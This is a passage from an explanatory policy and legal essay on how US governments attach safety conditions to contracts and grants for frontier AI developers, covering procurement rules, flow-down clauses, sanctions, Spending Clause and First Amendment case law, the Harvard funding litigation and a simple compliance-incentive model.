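# Safety Conditions on Public Money for AI Developers

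## How governments attach conditions to contracts and grants

A funding condition is a requirement an organisation must meet to receive or keep public money. An organisation may refuse the condition and forgo the money. The United States government has used such conditions to desegregate hospitals, to make software usable by disabled people and to tighten the computer security of defence suppliers. Since 2023, American policymakers and researchers have asked whether funding conditions could also get frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to adopt safety practices.

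A safety practice is something a developer does to reduce serious harm from its models. Most proposals concern testing a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid or make a nerve agent; guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy; and reporting incidents to the government. Testing alone does not cover security failures. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, asked for incident reporting as well, because such failures can happen whether or not a developer has released the model. He pointed out that unauthorised users had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

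A government agency needs no licensing power to decide what it buys and on what terms, as Tillipman argued in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). This matters because the federal framework for evaluating frontier models before release is voluntary, and binding duties come from a patchwork of state laws. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) described one of these, an Illinois act, as the first state requirement for annual outside audits of frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found it unclear what legal authority would let a president order developers to submit to vetting.

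Supporters of safety conditions on public money often cite the US government's cybersecurity framework as a precedent. Soon after President Biden's AI order of October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the government's buying power had made the framework a de facto standard, and that AI risk management could become standard in the same way.

### Contracts and grants

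Public money reaches private organisations by two main routes, which the law treats differently. In procurement, an agency buys something for its own use. In federal financial assistance, an agency gives a grant, a loan or something else of value so that the recipient can do work of public benefit.

The main purpose of an award determines whether an agency uses a contract or a grant. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when it chiefly wants to acquire property or services for the direct benefit or use of the federal government. It must use a grant when it chiefly wants to transfer something of value to carry out a public purpose that a federal law authorises. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. So an agency that buys access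 to a language model for its staff signs a contract, while an agency that supports a university's research on testing such models would normally make a grant. An agency may also use a procurement contract in a particular case if it decides that one is appropriate.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination based on race, colour or national origin, applies to federal financial assistance but not to ordinary purchases. The Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual* defines assistance broadly, with no minimum amount, to include grants, loans, federal land at a reduced price, the loan of federal staff, and free training. The definition excludes purchases at market value, insurance and guarantee contracts, and most tax benefits. The manual cites a 1990 appeal court ruling that Army purchases from Xerox did not bring the company under Title VI. It also explains that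 Title VI covers a railroad that receives federal money to repair its own crossings, but may not cover one that maintains federal property under a federal contract.

By the same reasoning, Title VI does not cover a developer that sells model access to every agency at market price. If the developer built a data centre on federal land, at a rent the government had lowered to help it, Title VI would apply. Hospital desegregation under Medicare was a condition of federal assistance, whereas the AI purchasing terms that federal agencies have written since 2024 are conditions on procurement. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) noted that agencies could also set requirements for AI through grants.

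### From a policy to a clause

A condition binds a supplier only once it appears in a document the supplier signs. The policy behind it can start as a statute, an executive order from the president, or a memorandum in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs agencies. It then has to enter the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for purchases by executive agencies. The FAR contains standard clauses that contracting officers copy into their contracts.

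Changing the FAR by formal rulemaking requires publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Agencies can act faster by issuing a class deviation, which authorises a departure from the standing rules for a whole class of contracts and can take effect before any formal rule exists.

The government can add conditions to contracts quickly, as an order unrelated to AI shows. On 26 March 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which directs agencies to bar contractors from "racially discriminatory" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities. *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026) cites the Constitution and federal law, including the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, as the basis for the president's authority. The FAR Council, which maintains the federal procurement rules, had 60 days to write interim guidance. It issued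 "model deviations" for agencies to adopt in 25 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Incorporates New Addressing DEI Discrimination Executive Order Provisions* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, adopted the clause through its own class deviation. GSA applied it to all its FAR-based contracts with immediate effect, but told staff that full enforcement would wait for a further clearance.

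Agencies had to put the clause into new solicitations from 24 April and into existing contracts by 24 July (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The first date was 29 days after the president's signature. Existing contracts are harder to change because both parties must agree to the modification. The government's leverage over those contractors comes mostly from what it can withhold later, such as an extension.

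Formal rulemaking comes later. The FAR Council is rewriting the whole regulation, and *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a tracker kept by the law firm Wiley, shows that it had published two sets of proposed rules by September 2026, with a last set to come. Litigation has not stopped the DEI clause in the meantime. Wiessner (2026) reported in *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* that a federal judge refused on 14 October to block the president's order.

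AI conditions follow the same process, sometimes more slowly. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" led to an OMB memorandum in December, and the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned that memorandum into a contract clause the following May, over nine months after the order.

If an administration sets conditions without a statute, a later one can remove them without a statute too. In April 2025 OMB rescinded and replaced the previous administration's memoranda on AI purchasing. Carson's letter made the same point about the executive order then in preparation, and urged the president to have Congress write any testing regime into law. A developer deciding whether to build an expensive testing programme has reason to ask whether the clause requiring it will outlast the next election.

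### How a condition reaches subcontractors

Frontier developers often supply the government through another company. For example, a consulting firm may win a contract to sort benefit claims and use a model it rents from a developer. The agency then has a contract with the consulting firm but not with the developer.

A flow-down closes this gap. It is a contract term that the main contractor must impose on its subcontractors, and they on theirs. The Department of Energy's clause flows down "to all subcontractors at all tiers". A draft GSA clause on protecting government data named its targets more specifically. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that it would reach model developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might not be party to the main contract. Inside Government Contracts reported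 that GSA put a final version of the clause into effect on 19 October 2026.

Tillipman argued that obligations will pass down the supply chain even where no clause requires it. The main contractor certifies that it complies, and a failure by the developer supplying its model can make that certification false. The contractor therefore has a strong motive to write incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on the use of government data into its agreements with the developer.

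A large contractor could plausibly dictate terms to an AI developer. It is less clear that a small reseller could, because it has little power over a company with millions of other customers. If the developer declines, it loses only the part of that reseller's business that serves the government, since the rule does not apply to purely commercial deals.

### Floors and discriminators

An agency can use a condition to exclude bidders or to rank them. A floor is a requirement bidders must meet to be eligible, while a discriminator is an optional feature that improves a bidder's score.

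Carson proposed a floor in the letter to the White House, under which a developer would get federal contracts only after its model had gone through a government-designed evaluation before release and received "a greenlight". Tillipman described how a discriminator might work with the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, under which developers may give the government early access to their most capable models. An agency buying AI could give a higher technical rating to bidders that had taken part, without requiring any bidder to do so.

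Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often the stronger tool at first, because it changes behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and that it tends to become a minimum requirement over time. The main evidence is FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation scheme for cloud services, which began as OMB guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was later written into statute. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors developed in a similar way. Because both schemes did become requirements, they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

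### Product conditions and firm-wide conditions

Conditions also differ in how much of a company they apply to. A product condition covers only what the government buys or funds. For example, the Department of Energy's clause requires the contractor to keep the AI systems "provided under this Contract" accurate and politically neutral by default. A developer could comply by offering government users a separately configured version, without changing its public chatbot.

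A firm-wide condition covers the recipient's conduct in general, including work the government does not pay for. Tillipman gives the example of NSPM-11, a presidential national security memorandum from June 2026. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. A firm could therefore lose a contract because of its conduct even if its product had no faults.

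A safety condition that applies only to the government's copy of a model does not directly address serious harm done through the commercial version, or by a thief who copies the weights before any release. It can still help when the developer sells the same product to everyone. According to Tillipman, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use, spread to commercial products because vendors found it cheaper to build in accessibility than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Whether the same holds for AI depends on the practice. Testing a base model for help with bioweapons covers all of the developer's customers, but changing a system prompt for a single agency affects only that agency.

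Carson's proposed floor falls between the two types. It is a condition on federal contracts, but the evaluation would come before the model's public release, and the letter recommended choosing developers for review by their size, not by the features of a particular model.

### What happens to a recipient that fails

The mildest sanctions are contractual. Under the Department of Energy's clause, the government first sends a written notice and gives the contractor time to fix the problem at its own expense. If the contractor fails to do so, the government may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation, or terminate the contract. A bad evaluation can also lead to the firm losing later competitions. For grants, an agency can cut off the funding.

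Debarment, which shuts a contractor out of new federal contracts, goes further than canceling an existing one. According to Latham & Watkins' *Executive Order Proposes New Contract Clause Regarding DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), the March 2026 order lets agencies debar contractors as well as cancel, terminate or suspend their contracts.

The False Claims Act adds liability for a false statement of compliance. Suppose a developer's contract requires it to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. It skips the tests, certifies that it has complied, and sends its invoice. The government can then sue over the claim for payment, on the ground that the developer obtained the money through a false statement. To win, the government must show, among other things, that compliance was "material", meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. Recent drafters have therefore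 put the word into the documents. Contractors under the March 2026 order must accept that compliance is material to payment, and the Department of Energy's clause contains a similar agreement. Grantees can face the same liability. Venable's *Trump Executive Order Imposes New DEI Contract* (2026) notes that a January 2025 order required certifications from grantees as well as contractors.

The threat of a penalty is only as strong as a court's ability to tell whether the developer kept its promise. A court can determine whether a developer ran a named test before a given date, but it is much harder to prove false a promise to use "reasonably designed" processes, as the Department of Energy's clause words several of its duties.

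### Four questions about any condition

How much pressure a condition exerts depends on the answers to four questions, which apply equally to a hospital in 1966 and a frontier developer in 2026.

1. How much does the recipient depend on the money? A firm that lives on federal contracts can hardly refuse. One with large commercial sales can, though Tillipman holds that contractors rarely walk away and prefer to fight over terms. After industry objections to the draft of the June 2026 order, the period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30.

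2. Who checks compliance? Under the Department of Energy's clause the contractor runs its own bias tests, re-verifies its compliance every year and hands over a summary if the government asks, although the department's instructions also call for independent testing. That is close to self-attestation, the recipient's own word that it complies. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found in 2024 that agencies had limited capacity to evaluate AI systems and the vendors behind them, so an official who received such a summary might not have been able to tell a good one from a bad one.

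3. How credible is the sanction? Termination hurts the agency too if its staff rely on the product, and cutting off a grant hurts the people whom the grant serves. A recipient that knows this may discount the threat.

4. How far does the condition reach? It may stop at the copy of the model that the agency uses, extend through flow-down to a developer that never signed a federal contract, or cover everything the company does.

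## Court decisions on what a funding condition may demand

A recipient's chances of successfully challenging a funding condition in court depend on who wrote the condition, whether the recipient is a state or a private body, and whether the condition affects what the recipient says. A safety requirement could be lawful in an act of Congress but unlawful in an executive order with the same wording.

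### Conditions that Congress writes

The Constitution lets Congress spend money for the general welfare and attach terms to it. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the leading case on how clear those terms must be, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress must state them unambiguously. A resident of Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, had sued over conditions there. She relied on a 1975 law that gave states money for disability services and included a "bill of rights" promising "appropriate treatment" in the "least restrictive" setting. An appeals court held that residents could enforce those rights, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, compared a spending law to a contract, which a state must accept "voluntarily and knowingly". He found nothing in the 1975 law to show that Congress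 meant states to bear the high cost of the treatment described.

A grant law that required AI developers to take "appropriate safety measures" would be open to the same objection unless it named the tests they must run and the date by which they must run them.

The clear-notice rule helps private recipients as well as states. In Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller (2022), a deaf and legally blind patient sued a physical therapy company that had refused to provide a sign language interpreter. The company took Medicare and Medicaid money, so federal disability law applied to it. But the Supreme Court held that she could not recover damages for emotional distress, because the company, when it accepted the money, had no clear notice that it might owe them. *Contract Law for the Spending Clause* (Listwa and Flaherty, 2025) criticises how lower courts have developed the doctrine.

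South Dakota v. Dole (1987) supplied the list of tests that courts still use. Congress had directed the transport secretary to withhold 5% of certain highway grants from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost 7–2. Under Dole, a condition must:

- serve the general welfare;
- be unambiguous;
- relate to the federal interest in the programme that supplies the money;
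- not induce the recipient to do something unconstitutional; and
- not apply so much financial pressure that it amounts to compulsion.

Justice O'Connor dissented on the third test because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building highways. The majority found that both concerned safe travel. Courts have seldom struck down a condition for being unrelated to the purpose of the funding.

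The Supreme Court first found a funding condition coercive in NFIB v. Sebelius (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused risked losing its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. Seven justices found this threat unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head", because the threatened loss exceeded 10% of an average state's budget. The highway money at stake in Dole was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget. The Court let the expansion stand but barred the government from taking existing funding away from states that refused to take part.

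Only states, not developers, can use this argument, because it rests on states' constitutional position as separate governments. States could raise it if Congress threatened their grants over their AI laws. Drug makers have tried a similar argument against Medicare's price negotiation programme. In 2025 the Second and Third Circuits, two of the regional federal appeal courts, rejected it because a company may leave Medicare, however much that costs. The same reasoning would apply to a frontier developer that earned half its revenue from the government.

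Private recipients can still rely on the rules that a funding condition must be stated clearly and must not make unconstitutional demands. It is less certain how much a company could gain from the rule that a condition must relate to the programme, because the cases that established it concern states.

### Speech and conduct outside the funded programme

A private recipient's best constitutional argument usually rests on the First Amendment's protection of speech. The government need not give anyone a grant or contract, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, it may not use the offer of one to make people surrender a right. Two Supreme Court cases define this limit.

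Rust v. Sullivan (1991) concerned Title X, a programme of federal grants for family planning. Regulations issued in 1988 barred Title X projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. A clinic that also did abortion work had to keep it physically and financially separate from the project. Doctors and grantees argued that the rules censored them. The Court upheld the rules 5–4, reasoning that the government had chosen to pay for one activity and not another, and that clinic staff could say what they liked outside the project.

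In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition by 6–2. A 2003 law funded private groups to fight HIV/AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Some groups objected that such a policy would make it harder to work with sex workers, who were among the people they most needed to reach. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside it. A group can't hold a belief only while it spends federal money, so the required policy also controlled what it said outside the programme.

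Justice Scalia's dissent shows how much the outcome depends on what a court counts as part of the programme. He thought the government could reasonably choose partners that shared its aims, much as it might decline to pay a group hostile to healthy eating to run a nutrition campaign.

Conduct gets much less protection than speech. Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) concerned the Solomon Amendment, under which a whole university could lose federal funds if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. Law schools objected because the armed forces then excluded openly gay people. The Court upheld the law without dissent, reasoning that Congress could have required access directly and so could also make it a condition of funding. The law schools had to send emails and post notices for recruiters, but the Court treated this as incidental to the conduct and noted that they remained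 free to criticise the policy. A condition can reach well beyond the funded programme if it governs an organisation's conduct.

Contractors also have some protection against punishment for what they say. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said he had lost his county contract for criticising the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that he could sue, but it applied the balancing test it uses for public employees, which weighs the speech against the government's interest in getting its work done. The ruling covered contractors who already had a relationship with the government and left open whether a firm bidding for its first contract could bring the same claim.

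### Conditions that a president sets by contract

A president who acts without Congress needs a statute that grants the power, which for procurement is usually the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The Act authorises the president to set policies he considers necessary to give the government an economical and efficient system for buying what it needs. It does not mention wages, vaccines or AI, so the argument in each case has been about how far a policy may depart from the aim of buying goods cheaply and well.

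The broad reading comes from AFL-CIO v. Kahn (1979). President Carter issued wage and price guidelines to slow inflation. They were voluntary for most companies but compulsory for those seeking federal contracts above $5 million. Unions sued, but the full District of Columbia Circuit upheld the requirement because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the guidelines and the goals of economy and efficiency. If contractors held down their wages and prices, the government would pay less. The guidelines applied to a contractor's business in general, which makes Kahn a precedent for a firm-wide condition. But the judges warned that their decision did not give the president unlimited power.

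In Liberty Mutual v. Friedman (1981), the Fourth Circuit refused to let the government apply its contractor hiring rules to an insurer that sold workers' compensation cover to federal contractors. The court found that any discrimination by the insurer was too remote from the price the government paid. The ruling bears directly on conditions that flow down to subcontractors, since an AI developer can be just as far from the agency that signs the contract.

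Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996) added a separate limit. President Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, on the theory that such strikes last longer and disrupt supply. Federal labour law lets employers hire permanent replacements, and the District of Columbia Circuit held that the president could not use contracts to take away that freedom, even if the order improved efficiency. Seven years later the same court upheld an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices of workers' right not to join a union. It accepted a fairly loose connection between informing workers and productivity.

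In Chamber of Commerce v. Napolitano (2009), a federal judge in Maryland also upheld a condition that went beyond the contract itself. The rule required contractors to use E-Verify, a government database, to check the immigration status of new hires across the United States, including people who would never work on a federal job.

The appeal courts then divided over two orders by President Biden. In September 2021 he required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that fewer sick workers would mean less delay. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the requirement. The Sixth Circuit thought the 1949 Act lets a president improve how the government buys, but not how efficiently its contractors operate. The Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power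 of great economic or political significance. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the requirement. Biden withdrew it in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit then vacated its panel's decision because there was nothing left to decide.

Biden's other order set a minimum wage of $15 an hour for work on federal contracts. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024 and the Fifth in 2025, while a Ninth Circuit panel held that it exceeded the president's power. The Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the vaccine rule, accepted the wage rule partly because it distinguished regulating employees' pay from governing their medical decisions. President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025, so the Supreme Court never resolved the split. His own DEI order of March 2026 relies on the same 1949 Act. Presidents of both parties have therefore defended the broad reading of the Act while in office, and their opponents have attacked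 it.

A funding condition is much easier to defend when a statute clearly authorises it. In Biden v. Missouri (2022), the Supreme Court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. Congress had authorised the health secretary to set conditions for patients' health and safety, and five justices thought the requirement plainly fell within that power. If Congress gave an official similarly worded authority over the safety of AI models, a developer challenging a safety condition would have a much weaker case than the contractors had against Biden's order.

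### The steps before Title VI money stops

Title VI combines a short prohibition with a slow enforcement process. Under section 601, nobody in the United States may, "on the ground of race, color, or national origin", be excluded from, denied the benefits of, or otherwise discriminated against in "any program or activity receiving Federal financial assistance" (Rosenbaum 2026).

The meaning of discrimination under Title VI has changed even though the statute's wording has not. According to Rosenbaum, regulations from the 1960s covered both intentional discrimination and policies that looked neutral but had discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that only the federal government could enforce the rule on effects, and in December 2025 the Justice Department dropped that rule from its Title VI regulations without advance notice or public comment. Rosenbaum considers the department's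 reading of the statute a misrepresentation. Whichever reading is right, a statutory condition can depend heavily on rules that a later administration controls.

Section 602 governs enforcement. In the main Harvard funding case, a federal judge in Boston, Burroughs (2025), in *Memorandum and Order*, went through what an agency must do before it stops the money:

1. It must tell the recipient how it has failed to comply.
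2. It must determine that it "cannot" secure compliance "by voluntary means".
3. It must offer a hearing and make an express finding, on the record, that the recipient broke the rules.
4. It must send a full written report to the House and Senate committees responsible for the programme.
5. It must then wait 30 days.

Even then, the agency may cut off funds only to the recipient it found at fault, and only for the programme, or part of one, where it found the violation. The Fifth Circuit enforced this limit in Board of Public Instruction v. Finch (1969). Officials had ended all federal aid to a Florida school district over segregation, and the court sent the case back because they had not made findings for each grant programme. The court wanted to stop officials from using the power to punish programmes that were free of discrimination.

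Section 602 also allows "any other means authorized by law", which in practice usually means a lawsuit. In its complaint against Harvard, United States (2026), the government asked a court to compel compliance. An agency that sues can skip the hearing and the report to Congress, but it must still give notice and attempt to secure voluntary compliance.

Section 601's ban on discrimination reaches further than the funding cut-off. Since 1988, federal law has treated a whole university as one programme under the ban. For most companies, the ban covers the entire firm only if the assistance goes to the firm as a whole. Otherwise it covers the plant or separate site that receives the assistance. A developer with a data centre on cheap federal land would therefore probably be bound at the data centre but not at its research headquarters.

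### What happened when the government cut off Harvard

The Trump administration tested these limits in 2025. After announcing a review of more than $8.7 billion in federal money, it sent Harvard a letter on 11 April with ten terms for keeping its federal funding. Harvard would have to have an outside auditor check every department for "viewpoint diversity", correct any imbalance through hiring and admissions, close its diversity programmes and reduce the power of certain faculty. Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts, citing antisemitism on campus.

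Judge Burroughs ruled for Harvard in September 2025. The government did not dispute that it had skipped the Title VI procedure. The record contained no notice of noncompliance, hearing, finding or report to Congress. The government's lawyers argued instead that it had ended the grants under a general regulation, which lets agencies terminate an award that no longer serves "agency priorities". Burroughs rejected that argument because officials had not mentioned the regulation until the termination letters, after the freeze. She also held that the regulation applies only "to the extent authorized by law", so an agency can't use it to avoid the steps Congress requires before cutting funds over discrimination.

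The government objected that this procedure gave discriminators more protection than grantees who lose money for ordinary policy reasons. That is a fair point about the result, but the judge replied that Congress chose the procedure to protect recipients from being branded as discriminators before anyone had established the facts.

The judge also ruled for Harvard on free speech. Only one of the ten terms related to antisemitism, while six concerned who could lead, teach or study at the university and what it could teach. Officials had tied the freeze to Harvard's refusal of the terms, which she treated as protected speech. She therefore found that the cut-off was illegal retaliation, and that the terms were also unconstitutional conditions. The government had argued that Harvard was a contractor and that the balancing test from Umbehr should apply. She declined to extend the test to a research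 university with grants, but said Harvard would win even under that test.

Finally, the judge found that the agencies had acted arbitrarily. She saw no sign that anyone had weighed the value of the research against the supposed benefit, or asked whether a particular laboratory had an antisemitism problem. The projects ordered to stop included a tuberculosis consortium and work on Lou Gehrig's disease.

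The government appealed, and the First Circuit heard the case on 5 October 2026. By then the government had largely stopped relying on Title VI. *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer argued that disputes over terminated grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that hears money claims against the United States. He relied on an August 2025 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Barrett, which sent challenges to grant terminations to that court and left challenges to agency policy documents with ordinary district courts.

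Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation, not a refund. He added that the government had conceded the district court's power over the letters that froze the money, and could not sensibly treat the termination letters separately (Harvard Magazine, *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*, 2026). The judges seemed doubtful of the government's position. "There was no investigation," Judge Lynch told its lawyer. As of early December the court had not ruled, so the order restoring the money remained in force. The money totals more than $2.6 billion, according to *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026).

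Which court hears a funding dispute matters to companies as well as universities. The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract, but it generally can't hear a free-speech claim or order an agency to resume funding. A recipient whose case is sent there might collect damages years later without getting its funding back.

The government has also sued Harvard, so far with no more success. In March 2026 it brought a Title VI case over antisemitism, which Judge Stearns (2026) dismissed that August in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*. The government had given Harvard formal notice on 30 June 2025 but alleged no violation after that date. It objected that if it had to show a later violation, it could almost never win, since any sensible defendant would reform as soon as it received a threat. Stearns answered that the statute was working properly, because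 Congress did not mean "to penalize a wayward funding recipient" but to bring it into compliance. He also held that a refusal to follow the government's exact commands did not show that voluntary compliance had failed, because the recipient's duty is to obey Title VI. The government has appealed.

In a third case, the Justice Department sued Harvard in February 2026 for data on individual applicants, to check whether the university still considered race in admissions. Judge Joun dismissed the suit on 2 November. *Federal Judge Dismisses Admissions Lawsuit Against Harvard* (Chiasson and Spenner, 2026) reported that the department had not shown that it told Harvard what specific failure it had found or that it would sue if Harvard did not comply; a deadline and a threat were not necessarily enough. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the government may correct the faults and file again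 (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*). Joun did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated or whether it must eventually hand over the data.

Columbia lost about $400 million in grants in March 2025 and agreed that July to pay more than $220 million to settle with the government. Colleges found in violation of civil rights law almost always reach compliance through voluntary agreements, according to WNYC's *Judge dismisses Trump administration lawsuit alleging antisemitism at Harvard University*. But Columbia settled after the government had cut its funding, without the hearing that section 602 requires first. In California, faculty groups sued over threats to the University of California's funding, and in November 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary order against cuts that bypassed Title VI's procedure.

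Winning in court did not restore Harvard's position either. *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that the university's federal research revenue fell nearly 20% in a year, to $506 million, and that federally sponsored research activity fell by about a third. An order to stop retaliating does not guarantee that a university will win new grants. An unlawful cut-off can therefore pressure a recipient even if a judge later reverses it, and a recipient with smaller reserves than Harvard's might give in before the ruling.

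### Three imagined AI conditions

None of these cases involved an AI safety requirement, but they make it possible to estimate how courts would rule on three such requirements. Each estimate assumes that the recipient is a frontier developer selling to the government.

**Testing the model that the government buys.** Courts would almost certainly uphold a requirement that a developer test a model for specified dangerous capabilities and hand over the results before an agency buys it. Agencies have ordinary statutory authority to describe what they need, and any large customer may ask for evidence about a product. If a president extended the requirement to all agencies under the 1949 Act, even the judges who rejected the vaccine mandate would have little to object to, because the condition concerns the quality of the government's own purchases. Rust also supports the requirement against a free-speech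 challenge, since the results relate to the product the government is paying for.

A losing bidder can still protest that a particular requirement goes too far, because procurement law allows restrictive specifications only as far as the agency needs them. Almost any government office could justify testing whether a model leaks data or obeys hidden instructions in a document. An agency that wants a model to sort benefit claims would find it harder to justify testing whether the model helps with nerve agents. The agency could answer that it should not help finance a dangerous product, but that argument is about public safety rather than the agency's own use of the model.

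The legality of a condition requiring a firm to test every model it builds would probably depend on who wrote the condition. Congress could very likely impose it. Testing is conduct, so FAIR is a closer precedent than Alliance for Open Society, and Congress could probably require the tests directly under its power over interstate commerce. The developer could not argue that it was compelled, as the states did in NFIB. Congress would still have to describe the tests clearly enough to satisfy Pennhurst.

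Lawyers have most to disagree about when a president imposes the conditions alone, by executive order. Supporters of the order could cite Kahn and the E-Verify decision, which both accepted conditions that reached a contractor's other business. They could add that a developer often builds several products on one base model, and that someone who steals an untested model's weights may use the model to attack government systems. Opponents would rely on the Sixth Circuit's view that the 1949 Act covers the government's purchasing and not its contractors' operations. They would also cite the major questions doctrine, since the order would in effect regulate how an entire industry develops its products. Reich would help them only if they could find a federal statute that preserves a developer's freedom to skip the tests, and there is no obvious candidate at present.

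The order most likely to survive in court would cover any base model underlying a product the developer sells to the government. An order that also covered experimental models the developer never intends to sell would have a much weaker connection to procurement. Where the developer sues could also matter. Kahn is still binding in the District of Columbia Circuit, but a developer based in San Francisco might prefer to sue at home and cite the Ninth Circuit panel's ruling on the minimum wage. Carson's proposed floor would face this dispute if a president imposed it by executive order.

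If Congress or the president required a developer to declare on its website, as its own view, that advanced AI could cause human extinction, a court would probably strike the condition down. The condition closely resembles the required policy against prostitution in *Alliance for Open Society*, because the developer would have to profess a belief to all its customers just to sell to the government. Many developers' executives have voluntarily said much the same thing, but that would not help the government's case, because a company remains free to stop expressing a view.

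The government's best reply would be to cite Umbehr and argue that a contractor, like an employee, accepts some limits on its speech. That test lets the government protect its work from disruption, but it is hard to see how a developer's silence about extinction would disrupt a contract for office software. If officials cancelled a contract because a developer criticised their policy, the developer would have a retaliation claim like the one Harvard won. Anthropic's two lawsuits over its dispute with the Department of War, discussed in a later section, test how such claims work for an AI company.

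Under the Supreme Court's decision in Zauderer (1985), courts give the government more room to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product than to compel other speech. A duty to publish the purchased model's scores on a named test might qualify. But in 2015 the District of Columbia Circuit struck down a rule that made companies say publicly that their products had not been found "conflict free", because the phrase carried a moral judgement about minerals from war zones. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish a score is easier to defend under these rulings than a duty to describe the model as dangerous.

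The government can get a discussion of risk more simply by paying the developer, as part of the contract, to write a report on the purchased model. It can then publish the report and add its own warning. Rust v. Sullivan allows the government to decide what it pays for, and the developer would remain free to disagree in public.

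## When the loss of public money would change a developer's behaviour

A condition that survives in court can still fail if the recipient would sooner lose the money than comply. A recipient that cares only about profit will comply when

q × V > C

V is the profit the recipient would lose if the government stopped paying. It is smaller than the lost revenue, because a supplier that loses a contract also stops paying to fulfil it. But V includes profit from later contracts the recipient expects to win, so it can be large even when current sales are small.

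The term q is the chance that the government both discovers a breach and punishes it. If inspectors discover nine in ten breaches, but officials cut off the money in only half of those cases, q is 0.45.

C is the cost of complying. For a frontier developer, it includes the staff and computing needed to test a model, and any sales the developer loses because the model comes out late or does less than customers want.

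The inequality follows from comparing two choices. A recipient that complies keeps V and pays C, which leaves V − C. One that takes the money and breaks the condition keeps V unless the government punishes it, so it keeps (1 − q) × V on average. Complying leaves the recipient with more when q × V exceeds C.

A recipient can also refuse the money openly, which loses V and saves C. A profit-seeking firm does better by complying than by refusing only if V is larger than C, so V is the most that a condition can make it spend, however good the enforcement. Penalties under the False Claims Act make cheating riskier, but a firm whose compliance costs exceed V will turn down the contract.

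A developer has even less at stake under a discriminator, because testing only improves its chance of winning the contract. If early testing raises that chance from 30% to 40%, the developer's expected gain from testing is a tenth of the contract's profit.

### A hospital in 1966

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, began paying hospitals in 1966. Suppose a segregated hospital had revenue of $10 million a year and expected a fifth of it to come from Medicare. Suppose also that half of any lost revenue would be lost profit, because the building and most of the staff would cost the same with fewer patients. V is then $1 million a year. Officials inspected hospitals, as the next section describes, so we can assume q is 0.8. The hospital could then expect to lose $800,000 a year in profit if it stayed segregated.

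Suppose the main cost of desegregating was that some white patients would go elsewhere. The hospital has $8 million in other revenue and loses $40,000 in profit for every 1% of that revenue it loses. Complying is therefore more profitable unless the hospital expects to lose more than 20% of its other revenue.

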